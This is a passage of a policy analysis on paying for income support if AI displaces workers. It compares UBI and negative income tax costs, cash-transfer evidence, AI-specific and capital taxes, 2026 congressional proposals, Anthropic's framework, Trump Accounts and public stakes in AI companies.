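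The case for paying everyone rests on inequality as well as unemployment. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that inequality could grow greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, because a larger share of income may go to owners of capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental work.) Support for the unemployed would not help people who keep working but earn less.

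Whether AI could pay for a UBI depends on how much growth it brings. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economic model, a UBI would cost 30% of the extra income AI creates. In the substantial scenario it would cost more than all of the extra income, and in the modest scenario it would cost six times the extra income. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity, but this is plausible only if growth is near the extreme end of this range.

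The gross cost of a UBI also overstates the burden, because most people would pay back some or all of the money in higher taxes. A negative income tax combines the payment and the tax by giving a fixed amount to people without earnings and reducing it as they earn more. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and the payment stops at earnings of $24,000. A $12,000 UBI with an extra 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave everyone with the same income.

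The negative income tax is much cheaper on paper, but still expensive. About 105 million American adults, many of them retired, have no job. Paying each of them the full $12,000 would cost roughly $1.3 trillion before any money went to low earners. A program that excluded retirees or was based on household income would cost less.

### What cash programs have shown

OpenResearch, a nonprofit whose funders include OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the largest recent US trial of regular cash payments. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The researchers chose the groups at random from low-income adults aged 21 to 40, whose households earned about $30,000 a year on average.

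In the first results, published in July 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, or roughly eight working days a year. Their employment rate was two percentage points lower. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, a drop of around 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the added time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

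Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the control group, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to friends and relatives. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these effects faded by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health, and recipients' debts grew along with their assets.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a state oil fund every year since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A likely reason employment did not fall is that residents spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. The OpenResearch trial could not detect such an effect, because 1,000 people are too few to change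 a local economy.

Neither program tested cash payments in an economy with too few jobs. Most Alaskans and most people in the trial could find work, and they used the money to supplement their wages. Nobody in the trial paid higher taxes to fund it, and everyone knew when it would end. A permanent income large enough to live on could reduce work by much more. That would matter less if jobs were scarce, because other people could take the hours that recipients gave up.

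### Purpose without work

An income program could meet everyone's material needs and still leave many people unhappy. Amodei's example of chess counters the claim that an activity loses its point once a machine surpasses people at it, since people still revere the best human players. It is a weaker guide to how most people would live, because few people are champions, and a job also provides company, a daily routine and the sense that somebody needs the work done.

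Experiments suggest these benefits are real. Reshmaan Hussam and co-authors offered some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and gave others the same money without work. The work improved mental well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other ways to spend their days, so the effect could be smaller for people with more freedom.

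Part of the harm of unemployment comes from its stigma, which could fade if most people no longer worked. In a 2014 study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, though little else changed. A payment to everyone might carry less stigma than a benefit for unemployed people.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that societies already know how to support people who don't work. Children, retirees, students, full-time caregivers and the unemployed make up more than half of all Americans. But most of them have or had a recognized role, and a 30-year-old whose profession has disappeared would need a new role.

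Opinions on the long run differ widely. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* describes a possible golden age in which people are free to find meaning outside work. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but much darker outcome in which AI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and weakens social ties. He considers the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent. Those societies were damaged by losing their institutions and self-rule as well as their livelihoods, and cash alone would not have restored what they lost.

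### Who would control the payments

People who live on a basic income depend on whoever sets the amount. Their only leverage is their vote, whereas workers can also strike or move to another employer. Even a popular payment can be cut. In 2016 Alaska's governor reduced the state's annual dividend to residents to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have paid, to help close a budget gap.

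Dependence on AI companies is a related worry. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that AI labs cannot design a new social contract for everyone else, because the people affected usually have to win such contracts from the powerful. The labs' proposals also come before the public has decided what it wants. This is a fair objection to companies choosing the terms, but not to their publishing ideas that a legislature may accept or reject.

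On a podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested that instead of cash, everyone might receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate to research. Supporters of such "predistribution" want people to have AI tools and capital of their own. Speakers also discussed this approach at a 2025 panel, *Why UBI won't save us from AI*.

A share of computing power would give people a claim on something valuable if AI becomes the main source of income. But people would have to sell it to pay rent, and its price could change quickly. If a month's share sold for $1,000 and new data centers then halved the price of computing, the next month's share would sell for $500. Recipients would still depend on the companies that run the hardware, unless they could move their share to another company. Cash is safer for basic needs. Payments from assets that people own raise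 separate questions about who holds those assets.

### How economists at Google DeepMind compare the options

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. They published the essay on July 9, a month after Amodei's. It now appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute notes that its essays reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view.

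Jacobs and Imas use four criteria:

- **Agency and democratic empowerment**, which bears on the worry that recipients would depend on others.
- **Welfare and resilience**, which concerns living standards and how well people can withstand a shock.
- **Durability across scenarios**, meaning whether a policy remains useful if AI's effects turn out milder or more severe.
- **Feasibility and implementation.**

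These criteria show a tradeoff between the programs in Anthropic's two upper tiers. Unemployment insurance is the most feasible because the law and the offices already exist, but it is less durable because it is designed for people who will return to work. Universal basic income would remain useful if they never did, but it would be very expensive if AI's effects turned out to be mild.

A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluates 24 labor, welfare and tax measures using an automated system of several AI agents, so the results depend partly on those agents' judgment. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax suits uncertain conditions because its cost rises automatically when people lose earnings and falls when they find work.

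Marinescu would deal with the uncertainty by running two programs at once. One is the temporary AI Adjustment Insurance for displaced workers. The other is a "Digital Dividend," funded by a tax on the digital sector, that would pay everyone a small amount and could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. At $50 a month for each adult, such a dividend would cost about $162 billion a year. It would do little for a displaced worker at first, but the government would already have a system for paying everyone if it later had to raise the amount.

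## Taxes on AI companies and capital gains

Amodei writes that if AI permanently lowers demand for labor, programs such as UBI "could be financed" by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher capital gains tax. People pay capital gains tax on their profit when they sell an asset such as shares.

In the framework, Anthropic also lists broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use (measured by tokens, computing power or revenue), and payments to the public funded by taxes on the digital sector. All are Tier 3 candidates that it does not yet advocate.

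Some news coverage made the proposal sound firmer than it is. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) is accurate, but the first sentence describes Amodei as calling on governments to impose the tax. The article mentions the condition about permanent job loss only later.

Amodei has been more definite elsewhere. He suggested a 3% levy on AI revenue and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it would cost his own company money (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). He also warned billionaires that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*).

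The phrase "relevant companies" also does not specify who would pay. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts possible taxes by payer, including data center operators, chip importers, data brokers, AI developers, their business customers and employers that automate.

### Why revenue could lag behind growth

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. Payroll taxes bring in 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

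Capital income is taxed more lightly. Dynan and her co-authors assume that the federal government would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income from AI. They reach this figure in four steps:

1. New investments that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them face a tax rate of about 10%.
2. Higher profits and income from existing assets face the 21% corporate tax, and then an effective tax of about 9% on shareholders' gains. Together these come to 28%.
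3. If half the new income is of each kind, the average rate is 19%.
4. Tax evasion lowers it to 15%.

By comparison, they put the average tax rate for the richest fifth of households at 25.9%.

The table applies illustrative rates of 30% on labor income and 15% on capital income to the scenarios in Anthropic's economic model. Amounts are in trillions of dollars for 2030, and the last row compares the extra revenue with the $3.24 trillion cost of a $12,000 UBI.

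| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor income | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Capital income | 13.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Tax revenue | 8.05 | 8.15 | 8.51 | 9.68 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 24.0% | 23.9% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Extra revenue due to AI | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Share of a UBI this would pay for | – | 3% | 14% | 50% |

Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity." In the extreme scenario, tax revenue rises by only 20% while the economy grows by 32%, because all the extra income goes to capital. The extra $1.6 trillion in revenue would pay for about half of the UBI.

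Even that assumes the government spends the same amount on everything else. Dynan and her co-authors point out that policymakers have kept revenue and much of federal spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If public spending stayed at 24% of GDP, it would rise by $2.6 trillion in the extreme scenario, and nothing would be left for a UBI.

A tax rate on capital of about 22% instead of 15% would pay for the whole UBI in the extreme scenario, provided that other spending stayed the same and owners did not invest less or move their money abroad. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for very fast growth, but only if Congress changes the tax system.

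Other countries could do worse than the United States. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, tax revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the budget is up to 28% worse off after counting support for displaced workers. One reason is that much of the profit from AI would go to companies based abroad. The US would lose less this way because most of the leading AI companies are American.

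### How the main taxes compare

| Tax | Who would probably bear it | How people could avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | Owners who sell at a profit | Hold the asset, or leave it to heirs | Lowers the reward for saving and discourages selling |
| Company profits | Mainly shareholders | Report profits in low-tax countries | Small if the tax exempts ordinary returns |
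| AI revenue | Customers, or shareholders if prices can't rise | Bundle AI with other products | Hurts firms with thin margins most |
| Tokens | Users of AI | Run a free model on their own computers | Raises business costs unless firms are exempt |
| Computing power | Data center owners and their customers | Build in another country | Directly discourages data centers |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including owners of capital | Spend abroad, or sell for cash | Little |

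### Why capital gains taxes bring in money slowly

Federal law taxes a capital gain only when the owner sells. If a founder's shares rise from almost nothing to $1 billion, the founder owes no income tax on the increase and can live on loans secured by the shares. If the founder never sells, the heirs owe income tax only on gains made after the founder's death, so nobody ever pays it on the earlier increase.

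Delaying the tax until sale also lowers the effective rate for people who do sell. If an investment grows by 10% a year for 30 years, a 20% tax at sale costs the investor as much as a 7.6% tax on each year's return. This is why Dynan and her co-authors put the effective rate on capital gains at about a third of the ordinary rate.

AI could therefore create enormous fortunes years before the tax brings in much money. If AI companies gained $10 trillion in value and their owners sold 5% of the shares each year, the top federal rate of 23.8% would raise at most $119 billion a year. That is less than 4% of the cost of the UBI. Actual revenue would be lower because pension funds, charities and most foreign investors don't pay the tax. A higher rate would give owners more reason to put off selling.

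Changing when people pay tax on capital gains could matter more than changing the rate. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a Washington think tank, wants to tax large gains as they build up or when heirs receive them. Dynan and her co-authors cite a less radical plan by Zachary Liscow of Yale, who would end the exemption for gains at death and raise the top rates on income and corporate profits. Liscow argues that current taxes already reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1%.

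### Taxing profits or revenue

A tax on AI companies' profits would raise money before shareholders sell their shares. Its effect on investment depends on which profits it covers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish the normal return, the minimum investors need to fund a project, from rents, the profits above that minimum. Suppose investors need an 8% return to build a data center that will earn 20%. They will still build it if the government taxes only the part above 8%, but a tax on the first 8% could make them cancel it.

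In theory, the government can exempt the normal return by letting companies deduct the full cost of investments immediately but not the interest on their loans. If a company can deduct both, the tax system may subsidize the investment. Rents are also hard to identify. If one AI company earns its investors ten times their money and nine similar companies fail, the investors as a group only get their money back, even though the successful company may look very profitable.

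A revenue tax is simpler but cruder. At Amodei's suggested 3% rate, a company with $100 million in sales and $98 million in costs would owe $3 million, more than its $2 million profit. A company with the same sales and $60 million in costs would also owe $3 million, or 7.5% of its $40 million profit.

The 3% rate is also very low for funding the UBI. It would have to apply to $108 trillion of sales, more than twice US GDP in the extreme scenario. The rate fits Marinescu's small "Digital Dividend" better. Paying each adult $50 a month would require $5.4 trillion of taxed sales, or about an eighth of GDP in that scenario.

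Taxing one sector also requires the government to define it, which is hard when a bank may train its own model to detect fraud and a carmaker may sell AI as part of a car. In World Commerce Review's *Future tax challenges in an AI-driven economy*, the economists Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström would avoid taxes on specific technologies for this reason. They prefer to tax capital income in general, at rates that aren't high by international standards.

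### When to tax tokens and when to tax computing power

Korinek and Lockwood think token taxes would be useful earlier than taxes on computing power. In the first stage they describe, AI replaces much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They would tax tokens only when households buy AI services for themselves. If a factory used AI to design brakes, taxing its tokens would raise the price of the brakes and then of the car. It would also discourage firms from using AI where it saves money.

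Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave computing power untaxed in this stage because chips and data centers are productive investments. They compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

In the second stage, AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn in more chips and power plants. Such a company pays little in wages or dividends and sells little to people, so taxes on income and consumption raise little from it. The government would have to tax the computing power. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at around 4%. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to grow for later.

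The second stage is hypothetical, so there is reason to be careful about acting on it now. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that both supporters and critics of AI who want such a tax rely on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

Token taxes also have a practical problem, because a token has no fixed size or value. The AI Daily Brief reports objections by the economist David Friedman, who notes that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis. Companies also split text into tokens differently, and the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. A flat charge per token would therefore favor some companies and languages over others. A tax on the price of AI services would avoid this, but neither tax would apply to people who run a free model on their own hardware.

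### The case for a value-added tax

Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on consumption should become the main source of revenue as labor's share of income falls. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), under which each seller pays the government the tax on its sales minus the tax it paid to suppliers. Suppose an AI company sells a law firm $100 of services, and the firm charges its client $500. With a 10% VAT, the AI company pays the government $10 and the law firm pays $40, for a total of $50, or 10% of what the client spends. A 10% tax on every sale, with no deductions, would collect $60, and more if the work passed through more companies.

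A VAT reaches owners of capital when they spend their money. If a worker earns $100 and consumption is taxed at 25%, the money buys $80 worth of goods, as it would after a 20% income tax. $100 in existing savings also buys only $80 worth. A permanent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't penalize new investment. But it would also tax retirees who have already paid income tax on their savings.

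Household spending makes up about two-thirds of US GDP. If that share held in the extreme scenario, a 10% VAT on half of the spending would raise about $1.5 trillion a year. Poor households spend more of their income, so the tax alone would take a larger share of it. A UBI of $12,000 a year would more than make up for this, since a person who spends $30,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $3,000 in VAT.

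The change may be smaller than it looks. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that the US income tax already works much like a consumption tax for most households, partly because their retirement savings grow tax-free. But very rich people may never spend most of their wealth, so a VAT would leave their fortunes, and the political influence Amodei fears they could bring, largely untouched.

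### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several taxes on AI or data centers, but none had become law by early December 2026. Leddy and Osmonbekov describe most of them.

| Sponsor | Proposal | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Bill introduced in August |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centers | Bill introduced in August |
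| Sen. Mark Warner | No immediate deduction for data center equipment | Bill introduced in July |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | The same, plus a tax on data center operators' receipts | White paper in August, further proposals in October |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | Technology taxes for an "AI Horizon Fund" to address job losses | Legislation proposed in September |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | A tax on data centers' energy use | Proposed in an op-ed |
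| Sen. Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, paid in shares | Bill introduced in June |

Casar's bill is closest to Amodei's suggested levy. Its rates rise when unemployment goes above 5%, so an ordinary recession would also raise them. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as childcare, eldercare and construction.

Warren made her case in *TIME* on May 27 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). She has also called for higher taxes on wealthy people and corporations. In March she reintroduced a bill for a 2% annual tax on people worth more than $50 million, about 260,000 Americans (Broadband Breakfast, *Elizabeth Warren*). In September, she and other Senate Democrats asked Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft how much a 2025 tax law had saved them on AI investments (Almazora, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*,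 2026).

Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) covers Kelly's plan. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) reports that Wyden presented his latest proposals on October 23, along with measures on wage security.

Taxes on electricity would raise little. Salinas expects $1.76 billion a year from hers, or about $6.50 per American adult. The Warner and Wyden plans also conflict with Korinek and Lockwood's advice not to tax the normal return on investment. The Tax Foundation warns that they could drive data centers overseas and prefers to tax the resulting profits. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings told lawmakers to reform taxes on capital broadly, since a special AI tax might slow adoption without raising much revenue.

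A requirement that data centers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need has gone further. On November 9, the Senate voted 73–25 to open debate on an infrastructure bill that includes it (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The requirement is not a tax and would not fund help for workers. Amodei supports the principle in the essay, and Anthropic has pledged to cover increases in electricity prices. But he thinks public anger about data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic fears, which cheaper electricity would not resolve.

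### Is Anthropic's offer to pay credible?

Anthropic writes in the framework that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" whichever tax the government chooses, but it doesn't define a fair share. The offer costs the company nothing for now, because the new taxes belong to a tier the US economy may never reach.

Some of the taxes would also cost Anthropic less than they appear. A levy on every AI company would not disadvantage it against domestic rivals, and customers might pay part of the levy through higher prices. A capital gains tax would fall on shareholders. A token tax that exempted business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, would miss most of Anthropic's sales because its customers are mainly businesses. Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when he and Lockwood published that advice. They state that the company had no input into it,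 and the exemption follows from a standard result in tax theory from 1971.

Amodei's suggested levy and Anthropic's interest in token taxes both came before these bills, which is also evidence against the charge of pure self-interest. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Fortune asked in September 2026 whether they supported the proposed taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on its token use.

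Anthropic went public in November 2026. A large tax on its future profits would lower the value of its new shareholders' shares, so management will face more pressure to oppose such a tax.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens the suspicion that they want to keep the gains for themselves, but it is no substitute for a tax, because the founders, rather than a legislature, decide how the money is used. Donors also generally owe no capital gains tax on shares they give to charity, so a higher rate would mainly affect the shares the founders keep. The pledges are also small compared with the cost of permanent income support. If the founders' equity were worth $200 billion, 80% of it would pay for a UBI of $12,000 a year for 18 days.

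A binding commitment would need a formula, a trigger that outsiders can check, and someone with the power to enforce it. Korinek and Lockwood discuss windfall clauses, in which an AI company promises in advance to share exceptional profits. For example, Anthropic could sign a contract to pay a public fund 10% of any annual profit above $100 billion. If it earned $300 billion, it would owe $20 billion, and the fund could sue if it didn't pay. The contract would also have to bind any company that later bought Anthropic or took over its business.

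Only a law could bind both Anthropic and its competitors. To support one, the company could specify the tax and rate it would accept and the level of job loss at which the tax should start. It could then lobby for a bill on those terms and publish what it spends on lobbying for and against AI taxes.

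## Capital accounts and public stakes in AI companies

Capital accounts and public wealth funds would make more people owners of capital before AI's gains arrive, an approach Anthropic calls "pre-distributive." A tax instead collects part of the gains after they have reached the owners. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economic model, AI adds $10.9 trillion a year to capital income. If the public owned a tenth of all capital by then, it would receive about $1.1 trillion of that a year, or $4,000 per adult, without a new tax.

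Early ownership also responds to Amodei's worry that the owners of AI will gain influence over policy, because a legislature that distributes shares now will have less to take from those owners later. But someone has to pay for the shares. A government that buys them must raise taxes or borrow now. The price already reflects what investors expect AI to earn, so the public gains more than it would from other investments only if AI companies do better than expected. Early ownership therefore works like insurance, because it pays most if AI grows very fast, when jobs may also be scarcest.

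### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

Amodei gives universal capital accounts one short sentence in the essay, but they are the main Tier 1 measure in the framework. Anthropic would start from the federal investment accounts for children, often called Trump Accounts, and change them in four ways:

- **Duration.** The accounts would become permanent.
- **Eligibility.** Young adults entering work and people in the occupations most exposed to AI would come first, followed by all working-age adults.
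- **Withdrawals.** Holders could use the money for retraining, moving, professional credentials and similar costs.
- **Holdings.** The accounts could receive shares in AI companies.

Anthropic does not say how much the government should deposit. A first round of $1,000 for each of roughly 200 million working-age adults would cost about $200 billion.

### How Trump Accounts work

Congress created the accounts in July 2025, and they opened a year later. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one. The government deposits $1,000 only for US citizens born from 2025 through 2028, so people now entering the labor market do not receive this deposit. Families and employers can add up to $5,000 a year in total, including up to $2,500 from employers. Gifts from charities and governments do not count toward the limit.

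The money goes into low-cost funds that track an index of mostly American shares, and the law excludes single-industry indexes. Holders normally can't withdraw money before the year they turn 18. After that, the usual rules for retirement accounts mostly apply, including a 10% penalty on many withdrawals before age 59½. Withdrawals for college costs are exempt from the penalty, but those for a displaced worker's moving costs are not, so Anthropic's withdrawal rule would matter.

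On October 1, 2026, the Treasury automatically opened accounts for about 60 million children whose parents had not signed them up. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), nearly 70 million accounts existed by December 1, and more than 27 million of them held over $9 billion, an average of about $330 each. Friends and relatives had contributed just over $1 billion. Much of the rest came from donors, including Susan and Michael Dell, who gave $6.25 billion.

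Only about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible. A parent has to claim the account and then separately request the deposit. A children's savings program in Maine similarly had enrollment of only about 40% when parents had to opt in. Anthropic's version could avoid this problem by paying the deposit automatically.

### How much an account could grow

A $1,000 deposit that earns 5% a year after inflation grows to about $2,400 after 18 years (1,000 × 1.05¹⁸) and $4,300 after 30. If the holder then withdrew 4% a year, which leaves a margin for bad years, they would receive about $8 a month from the 18-year balance or $14 from the 30-year balance.

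The government's own illustrations are more favorable. 401(k) Specialist's *4 Million Children Signed Up for Trump Accounts* gives an official figure of $6,000 by age 18 for a child who receives only the $1,000. This implies growth of about 10.5% a year before inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the $6,000 would buy what about $3,500 buys today.

The table shows the deposit needed to support someone who used to earn $60,000, again with a 5% real return. The last row assumes the holder withdraws 4% of the balance each year.

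| What the account pays for | Balance needed | Deposit 18 years earlier | Deposit 30 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $5,000 course | $5,000 | $2,100 | $1,200 |
| Half the old wage for one year | $30,000 | $12,500 | $6,900 |
| Half the old wage every year | $750,000 | $312,000 | $174,000 |

About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. Giving each $12,500 would cost $45 billion a year, which is expensive but possible. Giving each $312,000 would cost $1.1 trillion a year, about a third of the cost of a $12,000 UBI. Accounts of a realistic size could therefore pay for a course or several months without work, but not replace a wage.

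AI could raise returns, but not enough to change this for a small deposit. At 10% a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to $5,600 in 18 years, or about one month's pay for the same worker.

Adults' accounts would also have much less time to grow than newborns'. A 45-year-old who received $1,000 and lost their job five years later would have less than $1,300. Anthropic concedes that the measure "does not cushion near-term displacement", so it would need to be paired with income support. Allowing withdrawals for retraining would help sooner, but would leave less money invested for later in life.

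### Altman, Sanders and Trump on public stakes

A public wealth fund would hold shares on behalf of everyone instead of dividing them among individual accounts. Sam Altman pitched a government stake in AI companies to Donald Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI. Its returns could go to American households, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

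Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on June 2, when he announced his 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. An independent commission would run the resulting fund, which Sanders expects to be worth nearly $7 trillion. He wants the government to use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions that would hurt the public. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman met Sanders soon afterwards and said he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies.

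Trump told reporters on June 5 that a public stake in AI companies would be almost "a partnership with the American public". On June 10, the day Amodei published his essay, he said he would soon meet 12 to 15 executives and expected them to agree to "giving back" (Miami Herald's *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'*). Four people told the Washington Examiner that some of the leading companies had not known of any such talks. His administration had taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel the year before, but no legal mechanism existed for a general stake in AI companies.

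In early July, news outlets reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI developers would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and mentioned Trump Accounts as one place the shares might go. No agreement appears to have followed by early December, and Sanders's bill had not become law.

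### Companies and founders give shares on their own terms

Private gifts of shares advanced further than public stakes. When Anthropic published the framework in June, Trump Accounts could hold only index funds. On September 30 the Treasury made an exception for donated stock. Charities may now give children shares in a single listed US company if the Treasury approves (Lake 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). The exception meets part of Anthropic's request, but families still can't choose to buy AI shares for the accounts.

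Several donors have made pledges:

- Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, which also develops AI, promised one share each to more than 2 million children, mostly in lower-income areas.
- SpaceX pledged one share to every active account in November, and Elon Musk said he would match it. At the October price of about $148, the two shares would be worth $296.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift. He gave neither the name nor the amount.

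Taxpayers bear part of the cost of such gifts. A founder who first gives the shares to a private foundation avoids capital gains tax and can usually deduct the shares' full market value, up to 20% of income each year.

In October, Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose stake would increase as the company grows. Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock*, notes that the fund is a company owned by Anthropic and not a charity, so Amodei and other executives can decide how to use the money. The fund may do a lot of good, but the public has no right to payments from it and no vote on its spending.

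### How shares become payments

Shares provide cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells them. Fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their profits, so a public fund would probably have to sell some shares each year or wait for dividends.

Norway's oil fund invests in thousands of companies. The government aims to put about 3% of the fund's value into the national budget each year, which is the return it expects after inflation. Alaska's fund pays out 5% a year, based on its average value over several years, so one bad year on the stock market doesn't cause a sudden cut. The legislature then divides the money between public services and an equal dividend to residents.

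The table applies a 4% payout to three stakes in AI companies and divides the money among 270 million adults. It uses OpenAI's reported June value of $850 billion and the $2 trillion figure Brady gives for Anthropic's public listing.

| Stake | Value | Payment per adult per year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $6 | Reported talks, no apparent agreement |
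| 5% of Anthropic | $100 billion | $15 | Committed to a fund that Anthropic controls |
| Sanders's 50% of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | $1,040 | Bill, not law |

Even Sanders's fund would pay less than a tenth of a $12,000 UBI. Paying all of it would take a fund of $81 trillion, about 2.4 times US GDP. Public stakes could pay for much more if AI companies grew to many times their present value, but small voluntary stakes would still pay people far less than a lost wage.

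### Worker equity

Anthropic also names partial ownership of "AI enterprises" by workers as a candidate for Tier 3, but it doesn't explain whether this means the companies that develop AI or every company that uses it. The difference is large because employees of AI developers often own shares already, while a call center agent whose employer buys an AI system has no shares in the developer.

Shares in their employer would give workers little compensation for losing their jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers who together own 10% of it. It replaces 200 of them with AI and saves $56,000 a year on each, or $11.2 million in total. The workers' share of the saving is $1.12 million, or $1,120 each a year. That would barely help someone who has lost an $80,000 job, and people without a job when the scheme starts would receive no shares.

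Worker equity might still be useful before any layoffs if it carried voting rights, because the owners would then include people who would be harmed by automation. As of December 2026, worker equity was the least developed of these ideas. Research was planned, but Anthropic had not offered a design.

### Are AI shares too risky for these accounts?

A single company's shares can lose most of their value even if its industry does well. If half of an account is in one AI stock that falls by 80%, the account loses 40%. Donated shares carry an extra risk because children have to keep them for at least five years. Brady also points out that parents can't refuse a particular company's stock.

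The usual advice to diversify applies less strongly to someone whose job AI threatens. If AI replaces a paralegal, AI shares may have risen by the time the paralegal needs the money. The shares may fall if AI disappoints, but then the paralegal probably still has a job. A broad AI fund would protect the paralegal better than shares in one company, because nobody knows which developer will succeed, or whether the profits will instead go to chipmakers or AI's customers. The protection could fail in a recession that destroys jobs and lowers share prices together. Limiting AI shares to perhaps a tenth of each account would keep the possible loss small. The extra protection would also be modest, because the index funds already hold large listed companies that profit from AI.

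### Would richer families gain most?

The accounts are meant to spread capital more evenly, but they could widen the gap if some families add much more than others. Assuming the same 5% real return, a child whose family adds $5,000 a year in today's money would have about $150,000 at 18, while a child with only the government's $1,000 would have $2,400.

The Treasury replies that the accounts "level the playing field" by giving every parent access to something like a rich family's trust fund. Bessent has said that 86% of participants come from families earning less than $200,000 a year (Gore (2026), in *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). This is weak evidence, because the large majority of American families earn less than that and the figure doesn't show how much money is in each account. Larger public deposits for poorer children or a lower limit on family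 contributions would be a better answer. The Dell and Shotwell gifts favor lower-income areas, but a program can't rely on donors to do this every year. Anthropic's framework does not address top-ups.

### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion if blocking a dangerous model reduced the company's value by 10%, so it would have a financial reason to allow the release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes government stakes, according to Ma (2026).

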